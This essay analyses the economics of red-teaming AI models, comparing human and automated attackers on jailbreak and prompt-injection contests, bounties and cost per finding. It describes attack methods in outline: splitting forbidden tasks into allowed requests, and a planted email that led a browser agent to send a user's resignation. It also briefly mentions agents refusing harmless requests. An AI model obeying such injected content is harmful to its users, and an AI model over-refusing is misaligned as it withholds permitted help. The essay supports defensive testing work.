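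Valsorda thinks the main bottleneck is working out which reported flaws are real, and leave-one-out value does not measure an attacker's help with that. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. If the automated attacker had reported *a* to *f* among hundreds of false alarms, the expert could have saved the developer days of work by independently finding four of those six flaws.

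A red-teamer who finds nothing also scores zero on all three measures, but a failed search can be informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a serious weakness, and an expert would find such a weakness 80% of the time. If the expert finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%, which could be enough to justify a release. If a novice who would find it 5% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 49%. The developer therefore needs to know how good the searcher is. Anthropic's bounty participants, for example, found no universal jailbreak for a version of its defense that outside experts later broke.

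## Comparing people and machines on equal effort and cost

To interpret a failed search, a developer also needs to know how hard the attacker tried. Effort is hard to compare between people and machines because it can be measured in attempts, hours or money, and these can give different rankings. Suppose a person makes 20 attempts an hour, succeeds in 2% of them and earns $60 an hour. An automated attacker makes 1,000 attempts an hour, succeeds in 0.5% of them and costs $1 per attempt. The person has four times as many successes per attempt, but the machine has 12.5 times as many per hour. Each success costs $150 with the person and $200 with the machine.

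The quantity to hold constant in a comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing between a person and a program should compare them at equal cost. If it wants to know whether a criminal could break its model, the number of attempts may matter more, because providers limit access and suspend accounts that keep attacking. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to compare automated attacks by calls to the target model, which every attack needs and anyone can count.

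Information about the target can matter as much as effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that an automated search beat one defense against prompt injection 76% of the time without being told how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

### People and an automated search on 29 scenarios

That paper, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, also contains the most direct comparison of people and machines. In 2025 they held an online contest with more than 500 participants and ran their automated search on 29 of the contest's scenarios. Each scenario combined an agent's ordinary task, a harmful goal, a model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and usually a defense.

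The search kept a pool of earlier attacks. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a few of them, along with the target's responses, and wrote new versions. Another language model scored the new versions from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, one run | 69% |
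| The other two people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The search did worse than the crowd and one individual, but better than two other individuals. The best person's 75% is about 22 scenarios and the search's 69% is 20, so the lead is only two scenarios, which could easily be luck.

Nasr and colleagues also conclude that people collectively needed fewer queries than the search, with the best participant using as few as 50. But they seem to count a scenario as broken within 50 queries if any participant broke it within 50 queries of their own. If 100 people tried a scenario, they could have used 5,000 queries in total, compared with 800 for the search.

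Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, and that the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each. The automated search ran only once per scenario, with no restarts, although its results varied a lot between runs. It also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the researchers expect several parallel runs to do better than one longer run.

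Some of the contest's rules put people at a disadvantage. They scored only if the agent finished its ordinary task as well as the harmful one, while the automated search needed only the harmful one. Shorter attacks earned more points, which may have discouraged long attacks that would have worked. Participants also didn't know which defenses were in place, whereas the search received confidence scores from the filters it had to evade.

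Automated attackers have improved since then, notably with GPT-Red. OpenAI's GPT-Red paper, which Nasr also co-wrote, fixes some of the earlier weaknesses when comparing machines with each other. On the ten data-theft tasks, for example, OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each and plotted their successes against the amount of text each attacker had processed or written. The comparison with people is less careful, because the 84% against 13% result probably compares new machine attacks with old human ones.

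OpenAI reports no results for GPT-Red on the 29 scenarios. GPT-Red would very likely break more than 69% of them, but it couldn't beat the crowd, which broke all of them, so a new comparison would need harder scenarios.

### Pooling people and restarting machines

Much of the crowd's 100% success rate comes from its size, because small chances add up across people just as they do across attempts. A hundred people with an independent 5% chance each will succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. In the contest, fewer than 10% of submissions succeeded in 23 of the 30 combinations of defense and model that Nasr and colleagues list.

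Restarting a machine works the same way. If three runs of the 69% search were independent, together they would break 1 − 0.31³, or 97%, of the scenarios. If every run fails on the same 31%, three runs still break only 69%. The real figure is probably in between. Suppose half the scenarios always break, 12% never do, and each of the other 38% has an even chance of breaking in each run. One run then breaks 69% on average, and three runs together break 83%.

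The same applies to the hundred people. If each has a 10% chance on the same half of the scenarios and no chance on the rest, their average success rate is still 5%, but together they can break only half the scenarios.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts each then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −α, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. A test with *n* attempts per request therefore predicts the result for a larger number *N*:

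$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx \big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

ASR(*N*) is the share of requests broken at least once in *N* attempts. If the chance that an attempt succeeds averages 5% across requests and α is 0.2, a hundred attempts per request break about 49% of the requests and a thousand break about 68%. If every request had the same 5% chance, a hundred attempts would break 99.4%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 attempts to within one or two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

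The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it fits restarts of a program better than a person who learns while working through a problem. A developer can compare people and machines fairly without the formula by drawing random groups of three participants, counting the scenarios that each group breaks, and comparing the average with the number broken in three runs of the search.

### Why success should be plotted against budget

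Attackers also improve at different speeds, so which one does best can depend on when the test stops. He, Wen and colleagues compared 11 automated attacks on the same harmful requests. On a small Llama model, an attack that uses a language model to refine its attempts succeeded on 60.5% of the requests within five calls to the target, while one that makes random changes and retries succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the random method led 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two other methods by the fifteenth attempt.

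A chart of successful attacks against effort or cost, with one curve for people and one for the program, shows where the curves cross and where each levels off. A person might start well and then run out of ideas, while a program might start slowly and keep going. Ideally, a developer would draw separate charts for attempts, hours and money, since the curves may cross on one and not on another.

Counting only calls to the target can understate the effort an attack takes. The most successful method in He, Wen and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 98.7% of the requests on average, with only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it called its own attacking model many times to rewrite attempts before sending them. The count can also leave out human work. Eight fixed templates that researchers had written for an earlier study succeeded on 90.7% of the requests on average, a higher rate than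 six of the seven methods driven by a language model. The templates took almost no effort to run because people had already done the creative work. All seven methods used a small attacking model, so these results provide little evidence of how the templates would compare with GPT-Red.

A single figure for cost per success has the same problem as a single success rate. *TRACE* (2026) defines it as the average budget spent on each harmful request divided by the share of requests broken. Suppose an attacker breaks five of ten requests after ten attempts each and never breaks the others. If it gives up after 20 attempts per request, it makes 150 attempts in total, or 30 per success. If it gives up after 100, it makes 110 attempts per success, although the attacker is no worse.

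Speed is also hard to summarize in one number. Mulla and colleagues compared the speed of manual and automated attacks on Crucible by measuring the time from a user's first submission to the successful one. That time includes breaks, so a person who stopped overnight looks slower than one who solved the problem in an evening.

### How Anthropic measures effort

Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak filters use several measures of effort. The main one, in the January 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is the number of serious attacks found per query. Anthropic counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people may have joined the program to use the model for other things.

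| Version of the defense | Queries | Serious attacks | Serious attacks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Newest, which also uses signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The rate falls from the first version to the last, but the counts are very small. If the newest version were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

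For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading guides, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. Better practice material should produce more attacks per query, but participants may be less careful when queries are free.

The 5% rule could also leave out some genuine attackers, because someone who quickly finds a way past the filter and then uses it many times will have few refusals. If Anthropic drops that person's queries but still counts the attack, the rate will look too high.

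Anthropic estimates hours from its logs by counting the five-minute blocks in which a user sent a query. A person who sends one query and then thinks for half an hour gets credit for five minutes, the same as someone who sends one query and leaves. In its earlier program, Anthropic checked the log estimates against surveys that paid participants $50 to report their hours. It told participants that the payment didn't depend on their answer, but warns that the self-reports may still have made its estimates too high.

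The 198,000 queries against the newest version took an estimated 1,736 hours. That is nearly two a minute, so some of the human red-teamers were probably using programs.

Anthropic relies on participants' own reports of how long each attack took. The one serious attack on the newest version took 30 hours, and those on the version before it took 33 hours on average. These figures leave out the time spent by everyone who failed. The group worked about 58 hours for every hour that the successful person reported, so a developer that hired one person for 30 hours should not expect a similar attack.

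### What the work costs

Wages, prizes and computing can all be measured in money, but published figures usually cover only some of the costs. The prompt injection contest offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 per success and 15 cents per attempt. Those figures exclude the organizers' staff and the computing for 13 models, and many of the successes were repeats. Anthropic's first program paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, but the hours are uncertain enough that the rate could be anywhere from $13 to $29.

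Prizes can be cheaper than wages because participants who find nothing go unpaid. At $60 an hour, the 1,736 hours spent attacking Anthropic's newest version would have cost about $104,000 in wages, three times the program's top reward.

Judging the responses can be the largest running cost of automated attacks. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that develops jailbreak strategies and reuses them on other models. Two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours, and judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending because three judges scored every response. Testing the finished strategies on another model cost $1 to $3.

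Showing that an attack works reliably costs more than finding one that works once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates the cost of testing by multiplying the price per attempt by the number of candidate attacks and the number of attempts per candidate. At 10 cents an attempt, a full test of 200 candidates with 100 attempts each would cost $2,000. Screening all 200 with eight attempts each would cost $160, and only the promising ones would then need the full test.

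Training the attacker is a fixed cost, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-Red. Suppose such an attacker costs $10 million to train and $5 per finding after that, while people cost $300 per finding. The machine becomes cheaper overall after about 34,000 findings. A developer that needs a large supply of attacks for training could reach that number, but one that wants a single safety test before release probably wouldn't.

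The average cost per finding can also hide how expensive the last few are. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested AI agents on a practice computer network. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 made 29 findings for $89.70, and one built on Opus 4.8 made 31 for $112.40. The newer agent averaged $3.63 per finding, but its two extra findings cost $11.35 each. The paper estimates that a junior human tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage. No junior tester took part, though, and the network was deliberately built with many vulnerabilities, which helps automated attackers.

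### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a real network

A study of network intrusion gives a better comparison of costs, because people and AI agents attacked the same live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) invited ten security professionals and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a flat $2,000 and was asked to work at least 10 hours. The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours in each of two configurations, one combining several models and the other using only GPT-5. The researchers scored the first 10 hours of each run.

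The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one person, when scored on the severity and technical difficulty of its findings. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues highlight that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, but that figure is for the version using only GPT-5, which came seventh.

The $60 hourly rate comes from the average salary of an American penetration tester, but the people in the study earned up to $200 an hour. The table below uses both rates. To allow for false alarms, the last column adds the cost of an assumed four hours of checking per report at $60 an hour.

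| Attacker | Valid reports | Cost of 10 hours | Cost per valid report | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked person, at the average salary | 13 of 13 | $600 | $46 | $286 |
| All ten people, at the average salary | 69 of 71 | $6,000 | $87 | $334 |
| All ten people, as paid | 69 of 71 | $20,000 | $290 | $537 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | $590 | $66 | $359 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | $182 | $30 | $470 |

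The GPT-5 version is the cheapest before the cost of checking reports is included. With that cost included, it is more expensive per valid report than the mixed version or people paid the average salary, because nearly half its reports were wrong. The people's 69 valid reports covered 49 distinct weaknesses, so at the rate the study paid, each distinct weakness cost about $408 before checking.

ARTEMIS's bill leaves out the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched each agent the whole time and could stop it, and the university's IT staff watched the network. Paying one observer $20 an hour would roughly double the cost of the GPT-5 version. The salary figure also leaves out an employer's other costs, such as benefits and equipment.

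Participants did different amounts of work in the same number of hours. ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at once on average, and up to eight. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) adds that ARTEMIS was the only participant still submitting weaknesses after eight and a half hours. Jones works for Gray Swan, which sells an automated red-teamer. Among the people, time spent actively typing did not predict success, partly because some started a scan and came back later for the results. The top-ranked person had also studied the network extensively before the official start.

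With ten people and one run of each configuration, the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Ten hours is short for this work, which usually takes one or two weeks, and the IT staff let through suspicious activity they would normally have blocked.

The dollar figures for network intrusion can't be carried over to red-teaming AI models, because the work differs in several ways. Much of network intrusion is scanning for outdated software, weak passwords and misconfigured machines, and professionals have automated parts of that work for years. An attack on a language model may also work once and then fail, unlike a weak password, so showing that it is reliable takes more attempts. Success is harder to judge too, because people can disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful, while an intruder who gains control of a machine has clearly succeeded. A developer could still use the same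 accounting for its own red-teaming campaigns.

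## How labs can divide the work between people and machines

A developer that knows what people and programs cost per finding still has to decide which work to give to each. Large AI developers use both, but they publish far more about their procedures than about how they chose to divide the work.

### What developers report

When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red in July 2026, it said it would keep scaling the approach "alongside human and third-party red-teaming". Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train each of OpenAI's production models since GPT-5.3. People still do a lot of the work. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of roughly 12 hours each.

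OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the clearest example of a machine adding to what people had found. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against the agent, and it found attack strategies that neither the company's human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports had identified. In one case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

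This is evidence that the automated attacker adds to what human red-teamers find. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the attacker's strategies were new, or how many strategies only people had found. The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so some of its advantage came from better access.

Anthropic uses a longer series of human and automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an in-house automated attacker that imitates a human red-teamer. It can call the target up to 400 times per task, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts, and Gray Swan ran an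 automated attacker trained partly on techniques from its own contests. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek reports that internal red-teaming came first, followed by an outside bounty program of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak.

The results from Trajectory Labs needed a lot of interpretation. Its testers reported 11 candidate breaks of the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work on finding and fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those ten led to no working attack, and the other four worked only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Whether those four count as weaknesses depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent, so it can't be determined from a success rate.

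Gray Swan also reran 1,804 attacks from its contests on Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic reports this test only for models that contestants had not attacked, because contestants tailor their attacks to their targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the test, like OpenAI's rerun of old attacks on GPT-5.6, doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist new attacks.

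Microsoft automates attacks and scoring with PyRIT, an open-source tool, and relies on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and assess subtle harms. It also offers customers an automated red-teaming agent built on PyRIT. Microsoft's red team argues in SC Media that it needs human experts more than ever, particularly to assess dangerous capabilities, bias, and harms in other languages and cultures. Google has disclosed less about results. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed in the Gemini 3 model card that the model resisted prompt injection better than earlier models, but gave no absolute success rates.

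No developer seems to have published a comparison of people alone, machines alone, and the two together at the same cost. So these documents are good evidence of what developers do, but not of whether they have divided the work well.

### Four ways to combine people and machines

People can find a technique and have machines generate variations of it. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Red-teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps in areas such as misleading images. GPT-4 then wrote many more prompts based on theirs, and a classifier checked whether the system handled them properly. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) says automated tools need experts for the "cold-start", when a field has no data or templates to learn from.

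Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to find an attack technique and another hour to adapt it to each of 40 scenarios. At $60 an hour, the job costs $3,600. If a program does the adapting for $2 per scenario, the total falls to $1,280. This is cheaper than using the program alone only if finding the technique with the program would cost more than $1,200. The variants also have to be useful, and if one fix stops all 40, the developer needed only enough of them to test that fix.

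Machines can also search for weaknesses while people judge and extend the results. This works when checking a candidate is much cheaper than finding a weakness by hand. If a person paid $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each candidate, each check costs $15. Checking then costs $150 per real weakness when one candidate in ten is real, and $750 when one in fifty is. If people working alone find weaknesses for $300 each, the combination is cheaper only when more than 5% of candidates are real, even if the machine's search is free. Ahmad and colleagues expect judges to need more knowledge as models become more capable. With a judge who charges $240 an hour, the threshold rises to 20%.

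Extending a finding can mean building on an attack that nearly worked, or working out what else can be learned from the finding. OpenAI says it also learned from the records of attacks on Atlas how to improve defenses outside the model, such as monitoring.

A third option is for people to define new scenarios and for machines to look for attacks in them. This works better than machines alone when the developer has overlooked a type of harm, and better than people alone when a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions left out. Their simulations also suggest that people should write each scenario at several levels of detail. For harms to personal autonomy, attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time when the instructions named only the broad area and 15.3% when they named a specific harm. For psychological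 harms, the rate rose from 20.7% to 22.7% with the more specific instructions.

Machines can also suggest harms to test for. In research OpenAI published in 2024, a language model generated forbidden goals, and the company then trained an attacker to achieve them. A developer could therefore have a model list harms first and then have people look for what is missing.

Finally, people can attack whatever the machines failed to break. Suppose a program breaks 70 of 100 scenarios, and people would break 40, at $300 per scenario tried. If people's successes are unrelated to the program's, they will break 12 of the remaining 30, at $750 each. If people mostly break the same easy scenarios as the program, they might break only two, at $4,500 each. Human attacks are therefore worth buying here when the program failed because of its own blind spots, not because the target was strong. The developer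 can check which is true by giving people a random ten of the 30 before paying for the rest.

### Where the next dollar should go

All four arrangements follow from one rule, which is to spend the next dollar on whichever source has the higher expected yield of new weaknesses, weighted by severity. For source *k*, that yield is

$$\text{yield}_k = \sum_w s(w)\,\lambda_k(w)\,u(w),$$

where *s*(*w*) is the severity of weakness *w*, λ is the chance per dollar that source *k* finds it, and *u*(*w*) is the chance that nobody has found it yet. Any source's spending lowers *u*, so yields fall as the search goes on.

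Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend in blocks of $10,000. The model has 60 weaknesses of severity 1 that only machines will find and 20 of severity 3 that only people will find, so each group has a total severity of 60. Each block spent on machines finds half of the weaknesses remaining in the first group, and each block spent on people finds a tenth of those remaining in the second.

| Spent so far | Next block on machines adds | Next block on people adds | Better choice |
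|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30.0 | 6.0 | Machines |
| $10,000 | 15.0 | 6.0 | Machines |
| $20,000 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Machines |
| $30,000 | 3.8 | 6.0 | People |
| $40,000 | 3.8 | 5.4 | People |
| $50,000 | 3.8 | 4.9 | People |
| $60,000 | 3.8 | 4.4 | People |
| $70,000 | 3.8 | 3.9 | People |
| $80,000 | 3.8 | 3.5 | Machines |
| $90,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 | People |

Although the machines are five times as productive at first, $60,000 of the $100,000 goes to people. The expected total is about 84, compared with 60 if all the money went to machines and 39 if it all went to people.

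If the other assumptions stay the same but machines can also find the weaknesses that only people could find before, at 15% of the remainder per block, machines are better value than people for every weakness on the list. The whole $100,000 should then go to machines, which would find about 108 of the 120 weaknesses. But if machines find only 5% of those weaknesses per block, people should still get half of the budget. The best split therefore depends mostly on how well machines find what people find, which developers rarely report, and much less on how productive the machines are at the start.

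In practice, a developer doesn't know the list of weaknesses, but it can estimate the yield of people and machines from recent results. The yield is the chance that a successful attack reveals a weakness new to everyone, multiplied by the average severity of those new weaknesses and divided by the cost of a success, including checking. Suppose a machine success costs $5 and has a 0.8% chance of being new, while a human success costs $300 and has a 20% chance. A new weakness then costs $625 from machines and $1,500 from people. If people's new findings are three times as severe on average, people cost less per unit of severity, at $500 compared with $625 for machines.

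The rule accounts for only the next step, so it handles large fixed costs badly. The first $50,000 spent on building a new automated attacker may produce no findings. For a decision like that, the developer should compare the expected results of whole projects.

### Generalists, specialists and contest entrants

The same rule applies to hiring. In the earlier example, any expert has a 50% chance of finding each of 40 weaknesses. Suppose a specialist, such as a nurse, finds two of ten other weaknesses in a field that nobody else understands. The first generalist adds 20 weaknesses on average, and the next four add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If everyone costs the same and all the weaknesses are equally severe, the developer should hire four generalists before its first specialist.

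That changes once an automated attacker has found 32 of the 40. The first generalist then adds four, the second two and the third one, so the developer should start hiring specialists after one or two generalists. A second nurse would add 1.6, less than the first specialist in another field would add. If machines mainly find what generalists find, a developer should hire fewer generalists and recruit from more fields. The developer still needs a few people who can run the machines and judge their results.

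Contest entrants are most useful when very few people can break the target. In the earlier example, about 0.6% of people have the necessary skill, so 400 entrants give a 92% chance of including at least one such person. Another 400 would raise that chance to about 99%. If recruiting the extra entrants and judging their attacks costs $20,000, they are worth adding only if an attack that breaks the target is worth more than about $260,000 to the developer. At the same cost, the break-even value for the first 400 is about $22,000.

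Contests also need a target the developer is willing to expose and a result that is easy to check. They are a poor way to find harms that only a few specialists would recognize.

### Screening with a short test

A developer can give all applicants a two-hour version of the fixed test described earlier. Such a short test can't measure skill precisely. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.5 with later skill. If the developer accepts the top-scoring fifth of applicants, their skill will average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. But an exceptional applicant, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, has a 32% chance of being rejected. Accepting the top half cuts that risk to 7%, but lowers the average advantage to 0.4 standard deviations.

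The cutoff should therefore depend on the job. It should be strict for a small team of generalists, where every member's ability matters, and looser for a contest, where the best entrant matters most. Specialists should also judge some model responses that other experts in their field have already assessed for harm, because recognizing harm may be their main contribution.

The developer should also run its automated attacker on the test. Applicants who do well only on scenarios that the machine breaks easily may duplicate its work. The test should include several scenarios that some people could break but the machine could not.

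### Untested attackers and rotation

If a developer always picks the person with the best record, it will never learn what newcomers can do. Suppose a veteran adds weaknesses worth 2 per campaign, while one newcomer in ten would add 10 and the rest would add 0.5. The average newcomer then adds 1.45, so choosing a newcomer over the veteran loses 0.55 on average in the first campaign. But if that campaign reveals whether the newcomer is good, there is a 10% chance of gaining 8 in every later one. The expected gain is 0.8 per later campaign, so one more campaign is enough to make up the initial loss.

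One campaign often won't show which newcomers are good, because luck also affects their results. If a campaign identifies a good newcomer only half the time, the trial needs two further campaigns to be worthwhile. A developer might reserve a tenth of its places for untested people, though the right share depends on how much newcomers vary and how many campaigns remain. Some of those places should go to randomly chosen applicants who failed the screening test, because their results will show whether the test works. New automated attackers should also get trials for the same reason.

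Experienced people also run out of ideas on a familiar target. Suppose a red-teamer finds six weaknesses in the first week on a target, then four, three, two and one. If preparing for a new target takes a week, staying two weeks on each gives the highest average, at 10 weaknesses every three weeks. If preparation takes four weeks, staying four weeks is best. Specialists with a lot to learn about each system should therefore move less often than contest entrants who can start at once. Ideally, the developer would stagger the moves so that people overlap on targets, which makes it easier to estimate their skill.

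When a red-teamer's findings drop, the person may have run out of ideas, or the target may have few weaknesses left. The developer can test which by assigning a second person to the same target for a week. Distress is a separate reason to rotate people, and they shouldn't have to wait for their findings to fall.

### Lost skill and narrowed attention

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that automation should make red-teamers more skilled, not just increase the number of attacks. It compares red-teaming with content moderation on social media, where platforms automated much of the work to save money and handle more posts. Moderators had to work faster without more support, and many left or sued. The essay also warns that software may flag harmless posts and give moderators more to review.

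The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the essay contains no experiment with red-teamers. It dates from 2025, and its claim that scalable attacks rely on broad, predefined strategies doesn't describe GPT-Red well. Its point about context is more convincing, because an attacker can adapt very well within a scenario and still miss a harm that depends on local politics or customs.

Human red-teaming skill could decline because machines take over the easy targets on which beginners learn. The few people who can break the hardest models would then have no successors. The essay suggests using automation to train people on practice material that gradually becomes more disturbing, and having programs vary attacks that experts have written. Developers could also let beginners practice on older models. Such practice costs money without finding new weaknesses, so developers who follow the allocation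 rule will undervalue it unless they count its benefit to future campaigns.

People can consider a narrower range of attacks when they start from what a machine has chosen. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that there are now more attack techniques than any operator can track, and that agents can pick and run them from a plain-language objective. This saves people from learning hundreds of tools, but they may never consider the techniques the agent did not pick. A red-teamer who sees a list of the machine's findings may likewise focus on similar attacks.

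One remedy is to have people search for a few hours before they see any machine results. They will duplicate some of the machine's findings, but the overlap helps the developer estimate what both missed. A developer could also show the machine's results at the start to a random half of its red-teamers, then compare how many new weaknesses each half finds. If the informed half finds more, the worry that seeing the results narrows people's attention is probably misplaced for that kind of work.

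Automation also protects people from disturbing material, as its supporters argue, but only partly if people still judge the results. Feffer and colleagues used an automated attacker but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the responses. *Effective Automation* suggests that software could flag the obvious violations and show distressing images in a stylized form, leaving people to judge the difficult cases. That would reduce exposure, but the remaining reviewers would see a higher proportion of difficult material, so their hours may need to fall as the software improves.

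## How to pay red-teamers

The way a developer pays red-teamers affects what they look for, when they give up and whether they help each other. It also determines who bears the loss when they find nothing. Suppose a red-teamer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends 30 hours on a model and finds no weakness. If the developer pays that rate by the hour, it has spent $1,800, but if it pays only a bounty for each weakness found, the red-teamer has lost $1,800 worth of time.

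### Five ways to pay

| Scheme | What it rewards | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Measure of value it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Whatever a manager can see and judge | Developer | Expected contribution over years |
| Hourly pay | Time spent | Developer | Skill, through the hourly rate |
| Bounty per finding | Findings that meet the rules | Red-teamer | Value of each finding by itself |
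| Ranked prizes | Beating the other entrants | Red-teamer | Relative success on the scored task |
| Share by estimated contribution | Findings that few others make | Red-teamer | Shapley value |

Salaried staff, such as Microsoft's red team, can spend a week judging automated findings or teaching a beginner without losing income. Hourly pay suits outside specialists whose findings are too few to price one by one, but it rewards slow work. A fixed fee per task rewards haste, as with the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study who reused a sentence.

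Bounties, such as OpenAI's $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, pay for results. If a program pays only the first person to report a finding, the payment reflects what that finding adds to earlier reports. Unlike a Shapley share, the payment depends on the order in which reports arrive.

Nasr and colleagues' 2025 contest gave ranking prizes to the top seven finishers, from $8,000 for first and $3,500 for second down to $250 for seventh. The winner took 55% of that money. A separate $200 prize for each challenge went to the author of the shortest working attack, and rivals could take it over by finding a shorter one. That prize rewards people for shortening a known attack, which may show what makes it work but doesn't reveal another weakness.

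Theoretical work reviewed by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, suggests that a single prize works well when contestants are equally able and don't mind risk. Several prizes work better when ability varies and people dislike risk, which probably describes most red-teaming contests. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a contest held in March and April 2025, spread $171,800 over five kinds of prize:

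| Prize | Total | How people earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked prizes | $86,000 | Causing the most harmful behaviors across the models |
| Shared pool | $45,000 | An equal payment for each success |
| First-break bonuses | $25,800 | $300 for being first to cause every target behavior in a round on one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
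| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

No developer seems to pay red-teamers by Shapley value, but one contest's scoring came fairly close. Microsoft (2024) helped run a contest in which teams sent emails meant to hijack a simulated assistant. The points for each of 40 levels fell by 15% with every team that solved it. Ignoring a bonus for speed, if two teams solved a level, each got 85% of a sole solver's points, and if ten did, each got 23%. Shapley shares would be 50% and 10%. However, the points only set the ranking, and the top four teams received all the prize money ($10,000).

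### Why prize averages are not wages

The prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed had a $40,000 prize pool, or about $86 per participant and $4.60 per success. Few participants are likely to have earned close to $86, because the top 50 had about 88% of the successes. If prizes had been proportional to successes, those 50 would have received about $700 each and the other 414 about $12 each. In its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan held back winnings until a person had earned at least $100. Under that rule, most of the 414 would have received nothing at the time. The published results don't include hours worked, so nobody can calculate an hourly rate.

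The sponsors fixed the prize pool in advance, so the $4.60 average isn't a market price, which would be the amount they had to pay to get one more success. If participants had succeeded twice as often, the sponsors would have paid the same total in prize money and the average would have dropped to $2.30, although the work would have been no less valuable.

Contestants want more than money. Lakhani told Xconomy (2009) that people in most competitions spend far more than they can win back, and also care about status, learning and fun. Some are looking for work. Gray Swan offered the top ten people in its 2025 contest fast-tracked job interviews, and Kahn reports that its relaunched arena gives top performers a route to real testing jobs. Participants in Gray Swan's private arenas for AI developers sign nondisclosure agreements. Someone who can't show their findings to a future employer loses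 part of the reward and will probably want more money.

The $300,000 for the October 2026 contest is equally hard to interpret. It comes to $20 for each of Gray Swan's 15,000 community members, but many of them may not have entered, and prizes depended on results.

Bounty income is easier to interpret, but figures for the best hunters are a poor guide to what others earn. Black Duck's *Bug bounty programs* quotes an analysis of Facebook's program in which the top seven participants averaged 0.87 bugs a month and $34,255 a year. That is about $3,300 per bug. Some of them may have earned more from other programs, and the figures don't include the time less successful hunters spent.

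### What a larger reward buys

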